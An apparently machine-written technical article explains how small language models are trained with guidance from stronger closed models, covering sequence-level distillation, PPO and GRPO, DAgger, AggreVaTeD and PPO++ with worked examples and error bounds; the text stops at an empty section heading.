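# Training a small model with guidance from a stronger black-box language model

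## What it means to train a small model with a closed model's help

Guided training is a family of machine-learning methods that use the output of a strong language model to help train a weaker and usually much smaller one. The strong model is the guide, which papers also call the teacher, expert or oracle, and the model being trained is the student. The guide is often a closed commercial system whose owner keeps the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts) private and sells access through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text.

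Developers use these methods when they have one narrow job to run many times a day, such as sorting complaints or solving school arithmetic problems. A strong model does the job well, but every call costs money and sends data to another company. A small model is cheap to run on the developer's own machines, but it makes too many mistakes without further training. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) describes one of the simplest ways to reduce those mistakes. The researchers collected 4,000 answers from a guide and trained the student on the pairs of prompts and answers. The student did not receive the guide's weights, its training data or anything else from it.

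Besides supplying answers to copy, a guide can write parts of the text during the student's own trial-and-error training, as in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023). The guide there was the fine-tuned model from which the student started, so it was no larger than the student, and the trained students scored higher than it on most measures. Since the method needs only text from the guide, a bigger closed model could take its place. Much of the later work concerns how such help works and whether a student can also outperform a guide that starts out much stronger.

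### Text generation as a decision process

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers treat this as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. Suppose a student is asked "A pack of 3 pens costs 2 euros. How much do 12 pens cost?" and has so far written "12 pens make 4 packs, so the cost is 4 ×". The notation is as follows.

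- The state is the prompt x plus all the tokens so far: sₜ = (x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). Here it is the question and the unfinished sentence.
- The action is the next token: aₜ = yₜ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the number of options at 32,000 to 128,000. Two of them matter here, "2" and "3".
- The policy π(a | s) is the probability of each action in a state. A language model already computes these probabilities, so the model is the policy. The guide's policy is πᵍ.
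- The reward R(x, y) is a score for the finished text y. In the setup of *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) every token earns zero except the one that ends the text, which earns the whole score. Here R is 1 if the final answer is 8 euros and 0 otherwise.
- The value V(s) = E[R | s] is the average reward when the policy finishes the text from state s.
- The action value Q(s, a) = E[R | s, a] is the same average after the policy has taken action a.
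- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state.

Suppose the student gives "2" and "3" a probability of one half each. After "2" it reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and after "3" it corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer 10% of the time. The value of the state is then 0.5, the advantage of "2" is +0.4 and that of "3" is −0.4. Training should make "2" more likely, but the student receives only a 1 or a 0 at the end of each attempt, not these numbers.

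Chang and colleagues built their methods on two properties that distinguish text generation from tasks such as robot control. Each action only appends a token, so its effect is not random, and training can restart from any point in a text, whereas a robot cannot return to the moment before it dropped a cup. A developer can cut an answer at the multiplication sign, for example, and have any model continue from there. The part before the cut is the roll-in, and the continuation that earns the score is the rollout. Different models can write the roll-in and the rollout.

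### Copying and trial and error

Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on finished texts. For each text it minimises −Σₜ log π(yₜ | sₜ), which raises the probability of every token given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning the student writes its own answers, and training makes tokens more or less likely according to the reward that followed.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematical model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with one formula. Each token pushes the weights in the direction that makes that token more probable, and a coefficient sets the strength of the push. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so the student copies a guide's arithmetic mistakes as readily as its correct steps and never learns that they are mistakes. Reinforcement learning can make the coefficient negative, which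 pushes the weights to make a token less probable.

Most of the work on guided reinforcement learning uses one of two algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It alternates between collecting samples and taking several training steps on them, and it limits how far those steps can carry the policy. If r is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

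min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where clip holds r between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. In the pen example "2" can go from a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, a ratio of 1.2, before any further rise stops counting as a gain for that batch. The limit mattered a great deal in the original tests on seven simulated robot tasks. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all.

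PPO needs an estimate of the advantage, and for that it trains a second network to predict V(s). With language models this is awkward. The second network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn a value for every token from a reward that arrives only at the last one. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, drops the value network. For each question the student writes a group of answers, and the advantage of answer i is

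Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Every token in the answer receives this same number. If two of eight answers to the pen question are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs many more answers per question than PPO, because it measures an answer's advantage only against the other answers to the same question. The DeepSeek team drew 64 per question. Both algorithms usually include a penalty that keeps the student close to a reference copy of itself.

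The first GRPO runs took their rewards from a learned scoring model. Many later runs use a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of the result. In *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), for example, an answer earns 1 if it is equivalent to the known solution and 0 otherwise. This check takes little compute and is hard to dispute, but when all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the student learns nothing from the question. Plain GRPO therefore stalls most often on the hardest problems, which makes them an obvious place to use a guide.

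### Whose text the student learns from

Training is on-policy when the student learns from text it has just produced and off-policy when the text comes from another model or an older version of the student. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, use a separate term, offline, to mean that the collection of texts is fixed in advance.

Copying a guide's answers is off-policy, so it doesn't teach the student to recover from its own mistakes. In the pen problem, the guide never writes "4 × 3", so its answers never show how to recover from it. The student sometimes writes it, and then has to continue from a state that its training never covered. An older result from robotics and control, which Song and Zheng cite, bounds the damage. If the student errs at a rate ε on states the guide reaches, its extra loss over T steps can grow in the worst case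 with εT², so doubling the length of the answer can quadruple the loss. Real students often do better than the worst case, but the bound is most worrying for long reasoning.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) includes a small direct comparison of two sources of training answers for a 1.3-billion-parameter student, with no guide involved. Two versions of the student trained on sampled answers that had passed a correctness check. One used answers from the initial model throughout, and the other used answers from the current student. They did about equally well at first, when the current student was still nearly the same as the initial model, but the version trained on the current student's answers did clearly better later.

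### What a closed model returns

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual definitions. Distillation transfers a stronger model's abilities to another model by training that model on the stronger model's output. The trainer can see the stronger model's next-token probabilities with white-box access, but only its text with black-box access.

An open guide gives the student much more information than a closed one. After "the cost is 4 ×", an open guide might show probabilities of 0.92 for "2", 0.05 for "two" and almost zero for "3". The student can then minimise −Σₐ πᵍ(a | s) log π(a | s), which compares the two models over the whole vocabulary, and so learn in one step that "two" is also acceptable and "3" is not. A closed guide returns only "2". White-box access also lets the trainer run the guide on the student's own answer and see at which tokens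 the guide would have disagreed. With black-box access, the guide can still comment on the answer or continue it, but only in words.

Another drawback of training on a guide's text is that it mixes the guide's decisions (which button to click, what to answer) with its phrasing and tone. A small student has to learn both, although only the decisions affect the score. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) describes this problem in models that operate web pages.

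Black-box access is often the only kind available for the strongest guide models. *SODA* (2026) describes it as the practical reality with GPT-5 and Claude, and the November 2026 documentation for newer models describes similar limits. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not have that setting, but other models in the family do. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface that accepts requests in OpenAI's format but ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty. This interface also withholds the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates while working towards an answer. Anthropic's native interface can return a summary of the trace, so a student model may be trained on answers without the full reasoning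 behind them.

### Where the guide's text can enter training

Text is still a flexible medium, and researchers have found at least six uses for it.

- As target text: the guide solves the pen problem and the student learns to reproduce the solution by supervised fine-tuning. *SODA* calls this the standard baseline for black-box distillation.
- As a starting point: the guide writes "12 pens make 4 packs", the student finishes, and the reward for the ending trains the student. This puts the student in promising states that it would seldom reach alone.
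- As a completion: the student writes the opening and the guide finishes it. The final reward then estimates how good the student's last choice was for a writer as able as the guide, which is the guide's advantage rather than the student's.
- As a full solution or a hint when the student's own attempts all fail. The trainer can add a correct answer from the guide to the GRPO group, so that the rewards differ again, or show the student part of the solution in the prompt.
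- As material for a reward. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* a second network learns to tell the guide's answers from the student's, and the student earns more as its answers become harder to distinguish. Song and Zheng also describe rewards based on written criteria, which a model derives by contrasting the two sets of answers.
- As advice on actions, where the student operates a web page or a game and the guide recommends what to do in the situation the student has reached.

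These uses differ in how much of the text the student writes. The student writes none of it when the guide supplies target text, and can write all of it when the guide supplies a reward. When the guide supplies a starting point, the student continues from an opening the guide wrote. Song and Zheng caution against calling such training on-policy without qualification, because the opening did not come from the student.

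### Speed, final score and carry-over

Saying that guidance "helps" can mean that the student learns faster, performs better at the end of training, or improves on tasks outside its training. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

Reinforcement learning researchers worked out much of this before language models were involved. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) distinguishes the score before any learning on the new task (the jumpstart), the time needed to reach a set level, the final level and the total reward during learning. Two learners can reach the same final level with very different numbers of samples, and a method can win on one measure but lose on another. In tests on 49 Atari games, PPO won 30 and its rival ACER won 18 by average reward over all of training, which favours fast learners. By average reward over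 the last 100 episodes, ACER won 28 and PPO won 19. Similarly, a guided student that leads after a fixed number of training steps may not keep its lead.

Whether a method is faster also depends on what is counted. Taylor and Stone distinguish between counting the earlier learning a method draws on and treating it as a sunk cost. For a small developer, GPT-6's training is a sunk cost, but the queries to it are not. A student that needs half as many training steps but a million paid completions may not have saved anything.

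The final score can also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@n is the share that it solves in at least one of n attempts. A student that has a 25% chance of solving each problem on every attempt and a student that always solves only the same quarter of the problems both have a pass@1 of 25%. With eight attempts, the first student's score rises to about 90%, while the second's stays at 25%.

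Training can raise pass@1 merely by making the student more consistent. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reported that reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy over many attempts but not pass@n. The researchers took this to mean that training had made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. Song and Zheng (2026) still treat response accuracy and coverage of correct solutions as separate outcomes. In principle, a guide can take the student further than its own trial and error by showing it solutions it would hardly ever write. Only a rise in pass@n at large n would be good evidence that this had happened.

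Carry-over is the easiest of the three to overstate. Chang and colleagues scored their summaries on several measures besides the reward they had trained for, which helps guard against a student that merely exploits the reward, but the task was still summarising. The DeepSeek team trained with about 144,000 questions related to two English mathematics test sets and saw gains on Chinese mathematics tests as well. *DeepSeekMath* also reports a separate experiment, without a guide, in which training on one subject lowered performance in another. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained first on code and then on mathematical text. During the second stage, its score on school word problems rose from 5.9% to 21.9%, while its score on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 25.0% to 12.2%.

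## Training the student on the guide's answers

Sequence-level distillation is supervised fine-tuning on complete answers that a guide wrote. The name comes from *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016). Kim and Rush wanted translation models small enough to run on a phone, so they trained small networks on a large network's translations instead of human ones. Their best student had half as many layers as the guide and half as many units in each layer. It translated about as well and ran ten times faster.

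### From prompts to a trained student

With a closed language model as the guide, the procedure has four steps.

1. Collect prompts that resemble the student's future work. If there are too few, a language model can write more from a handful of examples.
2. Send each prompt to the guide and store one or more answers.
3. Filter the answers, for example by dropping those with a wrong result or an unreadable format.
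4. Fine-tune the student to minimise the average of −log π(y | x) over the remaining pairs of prompt x and answer y.

The quantity in step 4 is the sum of the token losses −log π(yₜ | sₜ). *SODA* specifies that only the answer's tokens count, so the student does not learn to write prompts. Suppose the guide's answer ends in three tokens to which the student gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Their joint probability is 0.36 and their total loss is 1.02. If training raises the first probability to 0.9, that loss falls to 0.43.

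### Why sampled text is enough

Ideally the student would match the guide's whole distribution over answers, by minimising

L = −Σ_y πᵍ(y | x) log π(y | x).

The sum runs over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it. But it is also an average, E[−log π(y | x)], over answers y drawn from the guide, so the developer can estimate it by sampling some of the guide's answers and taking the student's mean loss on them. The developer doesn't need to know the guide's probabilities, because its likely answers turn up more often in the sample. If the guide writes "4 × 2" in 92 answers out of 100 and "4 × two" in 5, the training set contains the two forms in those proportions. The developer can get log π from the student because they run that model themselves.

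As a shortcut, Kim and Rush trained the student on only the answer that the guide's search ranked as most probable. In German-to-English translation, this answer held just 1.3% of the guide's probability on average, yet training on such answers worked well.

Minimising L is equivalent to minimising the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

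KL(πᵍ ‖ π) = E[log πᵍ(y | x) − log π(y | x)], with y drawn from the guide.

The term log πᵍ does not depend on the student's weights, so training can ignore it. The reverse divergence scores text that the student wrote:

KL(π ‖ πᵍ) = E[log π(y | x) − log πᵍ(y | x)], with y drawn from the student.

Here the trainer cannot drop log πᵍ, because its average depends on what the student writes. When the student writes "4 × 3", the trainer needs to know whether the guide gives "3" a probability of one in a hundred or one in a billion. A closed guide doesn't return this probability, and sampling more answers is a poor way to estimate it because "3" may never appear.

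The choice of divergence matters most when the student is too small to match the guide exactly. Song and Zheng illustrate this with a two-peaked distribution and a student that can form only one peak. Forward KL stretches the student's peak over both, putting a lot of probability in the gap between them, while reverse KL fits it to one of the two. If a guide has two distinct ways of solving a problem, a small student that copies it might similarly learn a poor blend of both. Generative adversarial distillation takes its reward from a second network and does not need the guide's probabilities.

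### How mistakes compound

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a student trained to copy a guide incurs at most εT² more loss than the guide over T steps, where ε is the student's error rate per step and the loss at each step is at most 1. The bound grows with T² because the student has T chances to leave the guide's path, each with probability ε, and may then get every remaining step wrong.

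Ross and colleagues cite a formula for one such case. It fits a chain of binary outputs in which each output depends on the one before, so that a mistake makes all later outputs wrong until another mistake happens to cancel it. The expected number of wrong outputs is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2.

With an error rate of 1% per step, this gives:

| Steps | Wrong outputs if mistakes did not compound | Wrong outputs in the chain | Upper bound εT² |
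|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 28.7 | 100 |

The number of wrong outputs nearly quadruples from 10 to 20 steps. The growth slows later because the chain is never wrong more than half the time on average.

The quadratic bound assumes the student can lose marks at every step. A maths answer that earns a single mark at the end can lose only that mark. In that case, the general form of the bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) grows with εT. This is still bad for long answers. If each step has a 1% chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%.

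### Having the guide label the student's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The student first trains on the guide's demonstrations. It then acts by itself, and the guide labels each state the student reached by giving the action the guide would have taken there. The trainer adds these labels to the earlier data, retrains the student and repeats the loop. The guide can also take some of the actions in early rounds, when the student would otherwise spend most of its time in hopeless states.

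They tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a human expert as the guide, collecting one lap (about 1,000 labelled images) per round. A student trained only on the expert's laps did not improve with more laps, since they were nearly all alike and never showed how to get back from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds. The gain was much smaller in a test closer to text generation, where the student read handwritten words one letter at a time and used each guess to help make the next. The student read 83.6% of the characters correctly with plain imitation and 85.5% with DAgger. Only a small part of its input depended on its earlier guesses, whereas a language model writing a long answer works mostly from its own text.

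DAgger's bound on the extra cost is of order uTε. The new term, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the guide takes over immediately afterwards. If the guide can always get back on course at a cost of 3, then 100 steps at a 1% error rate add about 3, compared with a worst case of 100 for plain imitation. The bound grows linearly in T only if mistakes are recoverable, since u can otherwise be as large as T, and if the student achieves the low error rate in the states it reaches itself, where imitation may be harder. With language models, the guide's advice is also less certain. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable guide can mislead the student when the guide has to continue from a faulty opening.

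The developer cannot collect all of these labels in advance, because each round of training changes which states the student reaches. In theory, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to uT. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that in every round the guide has to judge whether it agrees with the student's action and, if not, supply a better one. This is expensive with a closed language model. Labelling each token of 1,000 answers of 500 tokens over 20 rounds would take 10 million queries, while sequence-level distillation on the same prompts needs 1,000. Querying at only a few points per answer would cost less, but the developer would still have to query the guide in every round.

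In more recent theory, plain imitation looks better than it does under the quadratic bound, at least for some students. Foster and colleagues analysed training with the log loss from step 4 and compared whole texts instead of single tokens. They assumed that the student can represent the guide's policy exactly and uses the same weights at every step. Under these conditions, the amount of data needed for imitation does not grow with length as long as the total reward is capped, and DAgger's extra queries bring no general advantage. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks were no harder to imitate, but their results on text generation were less clear.

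A small student usually cannot represent a much stronger guide, and its errors can then grow with length again. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained student with the best possible model of its kind. It shows that next-token training can multiply the best model's error by a factor proportional to the length T. So can any other objective that adds up losses token by token, including those of DAgger-style methods.

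Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example that involves no drift into unfamiliar states. One prompt in every T is unusual, and the student cannot fit it without getting worse at the rest. Failing on that prompt would barely affect average quality, but its loss adds up over T tokens and outweighs that of all the common prompts together. Training therefore fits the unusual prompt at the expense of the common ones, and more data does not help. For a simple class of models with two possible tokens, Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the factor from T to about √T, and proved under a standard assumption that no efficient algorithm returning a model of that class can do better in general. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for a transformer distilled from a closed guide.

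### The first imitation models

In early 2023 several groups trained open models on the output of OpenAI's systems. One of the best known was Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA that a Stanford team trained to follow instructions. In early results such models seemed close to OpenAI's, and the developers behind Vicuna, a similar model, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by fine-tuning GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal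 to or better than ChatGPT's.

Automatic tests gave very different results. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20% before the broad imitation training and 15% after it. ChatGPT scored 31%. Training had mostly changed the model's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model also used a list 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after it. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Crowd workers without expertise in a subject could easily mistake a confident, well-organised answer for a correct one.

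Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating a stronger model does not give a small model the same general ability, and that a larger base model helps far more than additional imitation data. But narrow imitation succeeded in their study, and that result is more relevant to a developer with one well-defined job. Training the same LLaMA model on about 6,000 factual questions and answers generated by ChatGPT raised its score on Natural Questions from 20% to 27%, closing more than half the gap with ChatGPT.

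### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a set of small models trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a training set of 804,745 samples averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. That is nearly 30 times the largest amount in the False Promise study. The students were existing open models from the Qwen and Llama families, trained only by supervised fine-tuning, for two or three passes over the data. DeepSeek owned the guide, but the students learned from its text alone, as they would from a closed model.

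The table gives pass@1 in percent for three of the Qwen-based students. AIME and MATH-500 are mathematics tests, GPQA Diamond covers science and LiveCodeBench covers programming.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
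| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

These are gains in ability, since the automatic checks do not score style. The DeepSeek team also trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled student.

Several things had changed since 2023 besides the volume of data. The samples contained the guide's full reasoning traces, which a closed model may withhold, so the student had a method to copy as well as an answer. The DeepSeek team removed wrong answers from the reasoning data. The base models were also stronger, and the two smallest Qwen students started from versions specialised in mathematics. Because these changes happened together, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

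In both studies, the students improved on tasks that their training data covered heavily, and larger base models made better students. LLaMA improved on the factual questions, and the R1 students improved on mathematics and code, which made up three quarters of their samples. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1 student beat GPT-4o on mathematics but was well behind it on science and programming.

### Why filtering can lift a student above its guide

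To build the reasoning part of the R1 data, about 600,000 samples, the DeepSeek team drew several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones. This changes what the student imitates. Let p(x) be the guide's chance of solving problem x, and let R(x, y) be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The answers that pass the check follow the distribution

πᵍ(y | x) · R(x, y) / p(x).

If the guide solves a problem 60% of the time, a student that perfectly copies its unfiltered answers also solves it 60% of the time, but one that perfectly copies only the correct answers always solves it. Filtering adds information from the answer key about which of the guide's attempts are correct. Drawing more answers per problem also adds harder problems to the training set. A problem that the guide solves 10% of the time has an 81% chance of yielding at least one correct answer in 16 attempts.

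R1's scores on AIME indicate how much room this leaves. It solved 79.8% of the problems in a single attempt and 90.0% in at least one of 64 attempts. A student will not normally gain all of that difference, because it has to apply what it learned to new problems without an answer key.

The development of R1 offers some evidence for the effect, although the student was as large as the guide. An intermediate version that scored 74.0% on AIME generated the reasoning samples. The team then fine-tuned the original base model on the full training set, and the resulting model scored 78.1%. On MATH-500, it scored 95.4%, slightly below the intermediate version's 95.9%. AIME is a short test and the training set included about 200,000 samples of other kinds, so filtering may not explain the whole gain. None of the small students scored above 74.0% on AIME.

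A check on the final answer also accepts faulty reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer, and it excludes problems that the guide never solves. If the developer keeps every correct answer, easy problems dominate the training set. With ten attempts per problem, a problem that the guide solves 90% of the time contributes about nine samples, while one that it solves 10% of the time contributes about one. Limiting the number of samples per problem corrects this imbalance.

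For tasks such as translation, which have no single right answer, a graded score can replace the check for a correct answer. In one of their variants, Kim and Rush had the guide produce 35 candidate translations of each sentence and trained the student on the one closest to a human translation.

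## Reinforcement learning in which the guide starts or finishes the text

In 2023, Chang, Brantley and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with guided feedback (RLGF), in which the guide writes only part of each text and the student learns from a reward on the finished text. By contrast, when a student learns by copying a guide's answers, the guide writes the whole text. RLGF's three main algorithms differ in which model writes the opening (the roll-in) and which writes the completion (the rollout).

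| Algorithm | Who writes the opening | Who writes the completion |
|---|---|---|
| PPO++ | The guide in a share β of cases, otherwise the student | The student |
| AggreVaTeD | The student in a share β of cases, otherwise the guide | The guide |
| D²LOLS | As in AggreVaTeD for the first α rounds, then as in PPO++ | The guide for the first α rounds, then the student |

This section uses the definition of the mixing parameter β from the revised version of the paper. β is the share of openings written by the guide in PPO++, but the share written by the student in AggreVaTeD.

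In PPO++, the guide might write "12 pens make 4 packs" for the pen problem and stop. The student writes the rest, and an automatic check scores the result 1 or 0. PPO trains its value network on these scores and updates the student with the resulting advantage, A^π. When β = 0, the student writes every opening, so the method is ordinary PPO.

In AggreVaTeD, the student might write "12 pens make 4 packs, so the cost is 4 × 3" and leave the guide to finish. Suppose the guide corrects the mistake and reaches the correct answer of 8 euros in 60% of its attempts, but would have reached it in 98% after "4 × 2". The value network now learns how well the guide does from each state, and the student's update uses the guide's advantage, Aᵍ. The student therefore learns that "3" is a bad choice, even if it could not yet have finished the problem correctly itself after "2".

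### Learning from an expert's completions

AggreVaTeD is a neural-network version of AggreVaTe (short for "aggregate values to imitate"). Ross and Bagnell (2014) designed AggreVaTe, in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, to fix a weakness in DAgger, which counts every disagreement with the expert equally. They give the example of learning to drive near the edge of a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert simply keeps the wheel straight, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only minimises disagreements may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

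AggreVaTe trains the learner on the cost of each action instead of the number of disagreements with the expert. In every round, the learner drives until a random moment and tries an action. The expert then drives to the end, and the trainer records the total cost from that moment on. If the action sends the car over the edge, the expert can't prevent a crash, so the recorded cost is high. As in DAgger, the trainer keeps the records from earlier rounds and retrains the policy, here to favor lower-cost actions.

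In the simplest form of Ross and Bagnell's method, the learner tries actions uniformly at random. This is unworkable for text because almost every random token would ruin the sentence. The error bound also grows with the square root of the number of actions, which is a factor of about 180 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Chang, Brantley and colleagues instead updated the student's weights with gradient steps on sampled text.

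### A small worked case

The difference between learning from guide completions and learning from guide openings is easiest to see in a task where the writer makes two decisions, first opening with A or B and then choosing an ending.

The guide opens with A 70% of the time and with B 30% of the time. After A, it gets a reward of 1.0 or 0.2 with equal chance, which averages 0.6. After B, it always gets 0.8. Its overall average is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.66, and a student that copies it perfectly has the same average.

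A student trained on guide completions can do better. The guide's advantage is 0.6 − 0.66 = −0.06 for A and 0.8 − 0.66 = +0.14 for B, so the student learns to open with B every time and gets 0.8. It could get 1.0 by opening with A and picking the good ending, but it never does. It may learn to pick the good ending after A, but it still learns to open with B, because the estimated value of A comes from the guide's completions, and the guide picks either ending with equal probability.

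A student that writes its own endings from guide openings can reach a reward of 1.0. The guide's opening is A 70% of the time, and from there the student tries both endings and learns to prefer the good one. Once it picks that ending more than 75% of the time, its average reward after A exceeds 0.8. It then also begins to choose A more often when it writes its own openings.

Ordinary PPO could miss this solution. While the student still picks its ending after A at random, with even odds, it earns 0.6 on average from A and 0.8 from B. PPO therefore makes A rarer, which gives the student fewer chances to practise the better ending. The guide's openings keep A in the training data until the student has learned that ending.

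### The guarantee for guide completions

Both guarantees rest on an identity that compares any two policies. For the student π and the guide g,

V^π(x) − Vᵍ(x) = Σₜ E[Aᵍ(sₜ, aₜ)].

The left side is the difference between their average rewards on prompt x. The right side sums over the T steps of the text and averages over the states sₜ and actions aₜ that the student produces. In the worked case, a student that opens with A and picks the good ending gets −0.06 and then 1.0 − 0.6 = +0.40. These add up to 0.34, which equals 1.0 − 0.66.

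AggreVaTeD tries to choose the action with the highest Aᵍ at every step. If the student falls short of that action's advantage by ε per step on average, then

V^π(x) = Vᵍ(x) + Σₜ E[maxₐ Aᵍ(sₜ, a)] − Tε.

The middle term is the student's possible gain over the guide. It is never negative because the guide's advantages average zero over its own choices, which means at least one action in each state has an advantage of zero or more. The term is large when the guide often picks an action even though it could have finished well from a better one. In the worked case it is 0.14, so a student with ε = 0 gets 0.66 + 0.14 = 0.80.

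The version that Ross and Bagnell proved leaves out the possible gain and splits the error in two. In terms of rewards, and after many rounds with plentiful data, it reads

V^π(x) ≥ Vᵍ(x) − T(ε_class + ε_regret).

Here ε_class is the average shortfall per step of the best policy that a model of the student's kind can represent, and ε_regret is how much worse the trained students do than that policy on the states collected in training.

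If the student can represent the guide's policy, it ends up doing at least as well as the guide, apart from ε_regret. This is because copying the guide exactly gives an average advantage of zero in every state, and the student's best available policy can do no worse. If the student cannot represent the guide's policy, this guarantee no longer holds. Even its best available policy may lose a little at each step, and the losses add up over the text. With a loss of 0.01 per step, a 50-step answer could score 0.5 below the guide, which is half the reward range when rewards run from 0 to 1.

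Ross and Bagnell describe how this could happen with two roads to the same goal. The short road is narrow, with cliffs on both sides, and the expert drives it fast and safely. The long road is safe for everyone, including the learner, but no policy available to the learner can stay on the short one. Because the expert always does well when it takes over on the short road, AggreVaTe trains the learner to choose that road, and the learner eventually falls off. With language models, a strong guide might finish a proof from an elegant but difficult first step. The student would learn to take that step but be unable to continue from it, even though it could have solved the problem by a longer method.

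### The guarantee for guide openings

The PPO++ guarantee compares the student with the best policy, π*, and holds however weak the guide's own completions are. Suppose training continues until the student can hardly improve by changing single tokens. Let ρ be the distribution of states in which it trains, and let ε be the average over those states of maxₐ A^π(s, a), the most the student could still gain by changing one action and then carrying on as usual. Then

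V*(x) − V^π(x) ≤ T · C · ε, where C = maxₛ d*(s) / ρ(s).

V* is the best policy's average reward. d*(s) is the probability that the best policy passes through state s at a given step, and ρ(s) is the same probability in training. C, the largest value of d*(s)/ρ(s), measures coverage. If the best policy always passes through a state that makes up only 1% of the training states at that step, C is at least 100, and a small flaw in how the trained policy acts in that state can greatly reduce its average reward. If training never reaches the state, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

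The guide in PPO++ is used to keep C small, which doesn't require it to score well. In the worked case it opens with A 70% of the time, so if all openings come from the guide, C for that opening is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. A guide that always opened with B would score 0.8, compared with this guide's 0.66, but would be useless as a source of openings because it never opens with A.

Coverage is hard to achieve for long texts, because a state includes every token so far. If the best policy always writes a particular 50-token opening and the guide gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.9, the guide writes the whole opening only 0.5% of the time, and C is nearly 200. In practice, many different openings lead to equally good answers, so the bound is probably far too pessimistic, but it does not guarantee success on long reasoning.

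Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, worked out a fuller version for a closely related method that starts the student from stored texts. With an exactly known reward, their bound becomes

V*(x) − V^π(x) ≤ 2T√C · ε_Q + 2T^(3/2) · r_max · log C / √K + λT log C.

ε_Q is the error in the student's estimates of its own action values, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of texts per round. K is the number of training rounds, r_max is the highest possible reward and λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. C now compares pairs of states and actions, and π* can be any good policy, even if it isn't optimal. The last term comes from the penalty, which limits the student's performance even with unlimited data. The theorem assumes that the value network can represent the true values exactly. A learned reward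 adds another error term that also depends on coverage.

### Combining the two

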